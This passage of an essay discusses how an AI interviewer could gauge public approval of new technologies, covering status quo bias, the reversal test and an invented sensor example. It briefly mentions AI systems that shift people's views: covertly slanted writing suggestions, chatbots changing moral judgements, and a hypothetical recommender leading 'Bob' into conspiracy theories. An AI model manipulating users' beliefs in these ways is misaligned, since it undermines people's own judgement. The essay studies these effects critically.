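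But the stories presented the disaster as a given, with no information about how likely an attack was, what protection would cost or whether it would work. A woman who learns that an attack would be twice as bad as she thought has a reason to support more spending. If she also comes to think it twice as likely because she just spent seven minutes imagining it, she has made a mistake. The experiments can't separate the effect of learning how bad an attack would be from the effect of overestimating its likelihood.

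Of the 78 substantive complaints about the satellite stories, 29 were about implausibility. One participant called their story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and others said theirs never explained how better cybersecurity could have prevented the disruption. Yet complaints about plausibility were more common in the satellite experiment, where opinion moved more. This suggests that a story needn't be very credible to move a group's opinion, though the people who disbelieved their stories may not be the ones who changed their minds.

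Participants accepted only about 17% of the AI's suggestions, and those who accepted more of its text didn't change their views more. This somewhat eases the worry that the AI's text was replacing their own opinions. But the AI had already supplied the opening, and the researchers had chosen the scenario.

Both scenarios were also about things going wrong. A better test of whether vividness informs people would have each participant write two stories, one in which the policy prevents a disaster and one in which the money is wasted. If people mainly learn from the stories, they should end up with much the same view whichever they write first, and should be able to say what they learned. If they end up favoring the view in whichever story they wrote last, the effect is mostly persuasion. Until someone runs such a test, an AI interviewer that uses vivid stories should accompany each one with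 an estimate of how likely its events are.

### A procedure for the interviewer

An AI interviewer should record a person's first reaction before explaining anything beyond a short neutral description of the technology. It should also ask for the person's reasons and how sure they are. It has to do this at the start because people remember their earlier views poorly. In Stockholm, fewer people said they had become more favorable to the congestion charge than actually had.

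Next, the interviewer should present information about what happened both to people who used the technology and to people who didn't. People who disagree about the technology should prepare this information and check one another's facts. Balanced information may divide people, as it seemed to with nanotechnology, but that isn't a problem if they disagree because they value different things.

If a technology is already in use somewhere, this information includes reports from its current users and from people who gave it up. Leaving out the people who gave it up makes approval look higher than it is, as it did in the invented robot town. They can also often describe problems that the remaining users may never have minded.

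The interviewer should then check for status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a way to do this when the question is how much of something to have. If someone thinks increasing it would be bad, the interviewer can ask whether decreasing it would be good. Someone who rejects both needs to explain why the present amount is right, because only a few of the possible amounts can be the best. If they can't, they may be favouring the present amount simply because it's what exists.

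Someone who opposes more street cameras, for example, can say whether they would like fewer. The test works equally well on people who have come to approve of the cameras. Residents who would have been appalled by 500 cameras ten years ago but are happy with them today can say whether they would welcome 1,000, or would miss 250 if the city removed them.

Bostrom and Ord accept several good reasons for keeping the status quo. The disruption of changing may outweigh the benefits, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system, or the possible losses may be much greater than the possible gains. They also concede that their reversal test is less conclusive for large changes, since a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best amount. New technologies often bring large changes, and some, like IVF, are hard to treat as an increase or decrease in anything.

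For those, the interviewer can describe the technology as something that has existed for years and ask whether people would abolish it. *Reversal test*, an online encyclopedia entry, cites philosophical work that re-examines a thought experiment about a machine that gives its users any experience they like. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, but when philosophers ask them to imagine that they are already plugged in, many say they would rather stay.

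A Californian survey that Bostrom and Ord describe shows how strongly people can prefer the arrangement they already have. It offered electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability, including their current one. Among customers with a reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Surveying only one group would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

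To measure how much an AI interviewer influences people's verdicts, its developers should run at least two versions, one built by people who favour the technology and one by people who oppose it. Both should have the same facts, and participants should be assigned to them at random. If 58% approve after talking to the first and 46% after talking to the second, the choice of interviewer changes approval by 12 percentage points. The true figure needn't lie halfway between, since both versions might run on a model with the same bias. A third group who read the facts without talking to anyone would help to reveal such a bias. Developers have good reason to expect a difference between the versions, because chatbots have shifted people's moral judgements in a single conversation, and Ashkinaze and colleagues cite an experiment in which covertly slanted writing suggestions changed people's attitudes.

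The interviewer should report both verdicts, with the reasons people gave for any change. For example, it might report that 40% approved at first and 58% approved after hearing what happened elsewhere, mostly because those who changed their minds had expected more accidents. This is more useful to a government than either figure alone, and readers who distrust one verdict can still use the other.

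### An invented example

Suppose a region installs floor sensors in the homes of old people who live alone, to alert a nurse if someone falls or stops following their usual routine. Before the sensors arrive, 40% of residents approve of them. Five years later, 70% of the same residents approve.

An AI interviewer now questions people in a similar region that has no sensors. It divides them at random into three groups, with these results:

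| Group | Approve |
|---|---|
| Short description only | 40% |
| Description and information about outcomes | 52% |
| Description and a false statement that the sensors are decades old | 48% |

Approval rose by 30 points in the first region. Information about outcomes accounts for 12 of those points, and describing the sensors as old accounts for another 8. The remaining 10 are unexplained. They may reflect things people learn only by living with the sensors, such as how quickly they forget about them, or they may reflect adaptation or a change in values.

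This evidence supports an estimate of informed approval between 52% and 62%. The lower figure includes only the approval that information can produce by itself. The upper figure also includes the 10 unexplained points and leaves out only the 8 that came from making the sensors seem old. The sensors pass at either figure if the government requires a simple majority, but if it requires 60%, whether they pass depends almost entirely on the unexplained points, and the interviewer should say so.

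The calculation assumes that the effects add together. To test this, the interviewer could give a fourth group both the information and the false date. If 60% of them approved, the assumption would hold for these two influences. If 66% approved, perhaps because people trust good results more when they think the results go back decades, the false date would add 14 points among informed people instead of 8. Subtracting 14 from 70 would lower the top of the range to 56%.

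It also assumes that the 8 points are a bias in favour of old things. They could equally come from removing a bias against new things, since people who read the short description presumably thought the sensors were new. In that case, the 8 points would be a correction, and the range would be 60% to 70%. Or people may reasonably trust an old device because its dangers have had time to show. The interviewer can learn something about this by asking people why the date mattered to them.

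Even if all the assumptions hold, the upper end of the range would have a margin of error of about five points due to chance, with 1,000 people in each group.

The reasons residents give may also help explain the unexplained 10 points. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, distinguishes between reasons that concern the thing a person prefers and the benefits of having the preference. A short child who dreams of basketball stardom may be better off wanting something else, but that doesn't make the alternative a better life. Likewise, "My mother fell and the nurse came" is a reason to approve of the sensors, while "There was no point in staying angry about them" is only a reason to stop minding them. If most residents who changed their minds gave the second kind of answer, the lower end of the range would be the better estimate. This test isn't reliable,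 since people don't always know why they changed their minds.

### When first reactions deserve more weight

An informed verdict should usually count for more than a first reaction because it rests on more evidence. That presumption weakens in three situations.

The first is a step that can't be undone. Suppose that over thirty years a technology would bring a city 10 units of benefit a year if it turned out well, or 10 units of harm a year if it turned out badly. The city can adopt it permanently now, or wait five years to see how it turns out in another city and then decide. If there is an 80% chance that it will turn out well, adopting it now is worth 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 300 = 180 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 250 = 200, so the city should wait. It should adopt at once only if the chance of success is above about 86%.

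A doubt too weak to justify rejecting a technology can still justify delaying it, if people will learn something from the delay. Widespread unease can raise such doubts, even when nobody can yet say exactly what is wrong. Yudkowsky would similarly require much less agreement among people's extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about.

Another reason not to count only informed verdicts is that a technology can harm people who don't use it, and those people may have no informed verdict to give. If a company lends AI glasses to 500 people for a year, most of the passers-by they film will never know about it. A government that counted only informed verdicts would leave those passers-by out.

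Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving extra weight, or even a veto, to people an AI system could harm. If developers asked users whether they would enjoy an AI that could generate copyrighted stories, most might say yes, but the copyright holders would have good grounds to refuse. People who suffer a harm also tend to know more about it than others. This argument favours their first reactions only until the harm occurs. After that, they have experience of their own, and an interviewer should ask them about it separately.

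First reactions also matter more when a technology changes the people who judge it, because they are the only verdicts that the technology hasn't influenced. Bob's later enthusiasm for conspiracy theories is no evidence that the system was right to show him the first one. Researchers have found much milder changes in chatbot users, but some, such as a greater readiness to think that AI is conscious, bear directly on how people will judge AI.

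A first reaction is a valuable record of what people cared about beforehand, though it isn't necessarily right. The would-be poet first preferred a life he would hate. Pettigrew's weighted average of past, present and future selves could let the earlier values count without deciding everything. An AI interviewer shouldn't choose the weights for other people, but it can report how the answer changes with them.

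### The objection that this protects whatever exists

Each of these arguments gives opponents of a new technology more influence, and someone who wants change will say that they amount to status quo bias with better manners. Carroll and colleagues provide some support for this. They looked for a way to let an AI influence people only when the influence was clearly desirable, and proposed the condition

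$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

Whatever their state of mind, the person must expect to do at least as well under the system's policy, *π*, as they would if the system did nothing. Doing nothing always passes this test. In Bob's case it is the only policy that passes, because his original self would object to any conspiracy videos. If every possible outlook can block a change, hardly any changes get through, and the existing arrangement never has to pass the same test.

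Bostrom and Ord offer a thought experiment that challenges people who think it would be bad to raise human intelligence. Poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists develop a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate, and everybody takes it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they have ever been. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. But if it is good to let intelligence rise now, it is hard to explain why it would have been bad to raise it by the same amount in the first place. The usual appeal to the drawbacks of change doesn't help, because they arise in both cases.

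Nebel offers the best defence of preferring what exists. He argues that people can have a reason to preserve something valuable that already exists, but no such reason to create something equally valuable in its place. It would then sometimes be rational to prefer the status quo. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog essay, replies that this merely turns a known bias into a theory.

Even if Nebel is right, his argument supports first reactions only until the technology arrives. Once millions of people have had chatbot friends for ten years, those friendships may also be existing things of value, and the same argument would count against taking them away. The argument can justify caution about both adopting a technology and abolishing it, but it can't show that the first verdict was better than the later one.

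Part of the objection is correct, because waiting also harms people. If doctors had observed the moratorium on IVF that Kass called for in 1971, some couples would have become too old to have children before it ended. They wouldn't have appeared in any survey of people harmed by a technology. An interviewer should therefore ask the same three questions about leaving things alone. Refusing a congestion charge is easy to reverse, but it leaves people beside busy roads breathing the fumes. Children who have never known a quiet street may also not think to ask for one.

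The objection is strongest when people use first reactions to veto a technology, and much weaker when they use them to obtain a trial with a fixed end, a way to opt out, or compensation for those made worse off. These measures take some of supporters' time and money, and they produce the evidence that both sides lack. After a five-year trial, people who still object need more than their initial reaction, unless the trial has changed the people judging the technology.
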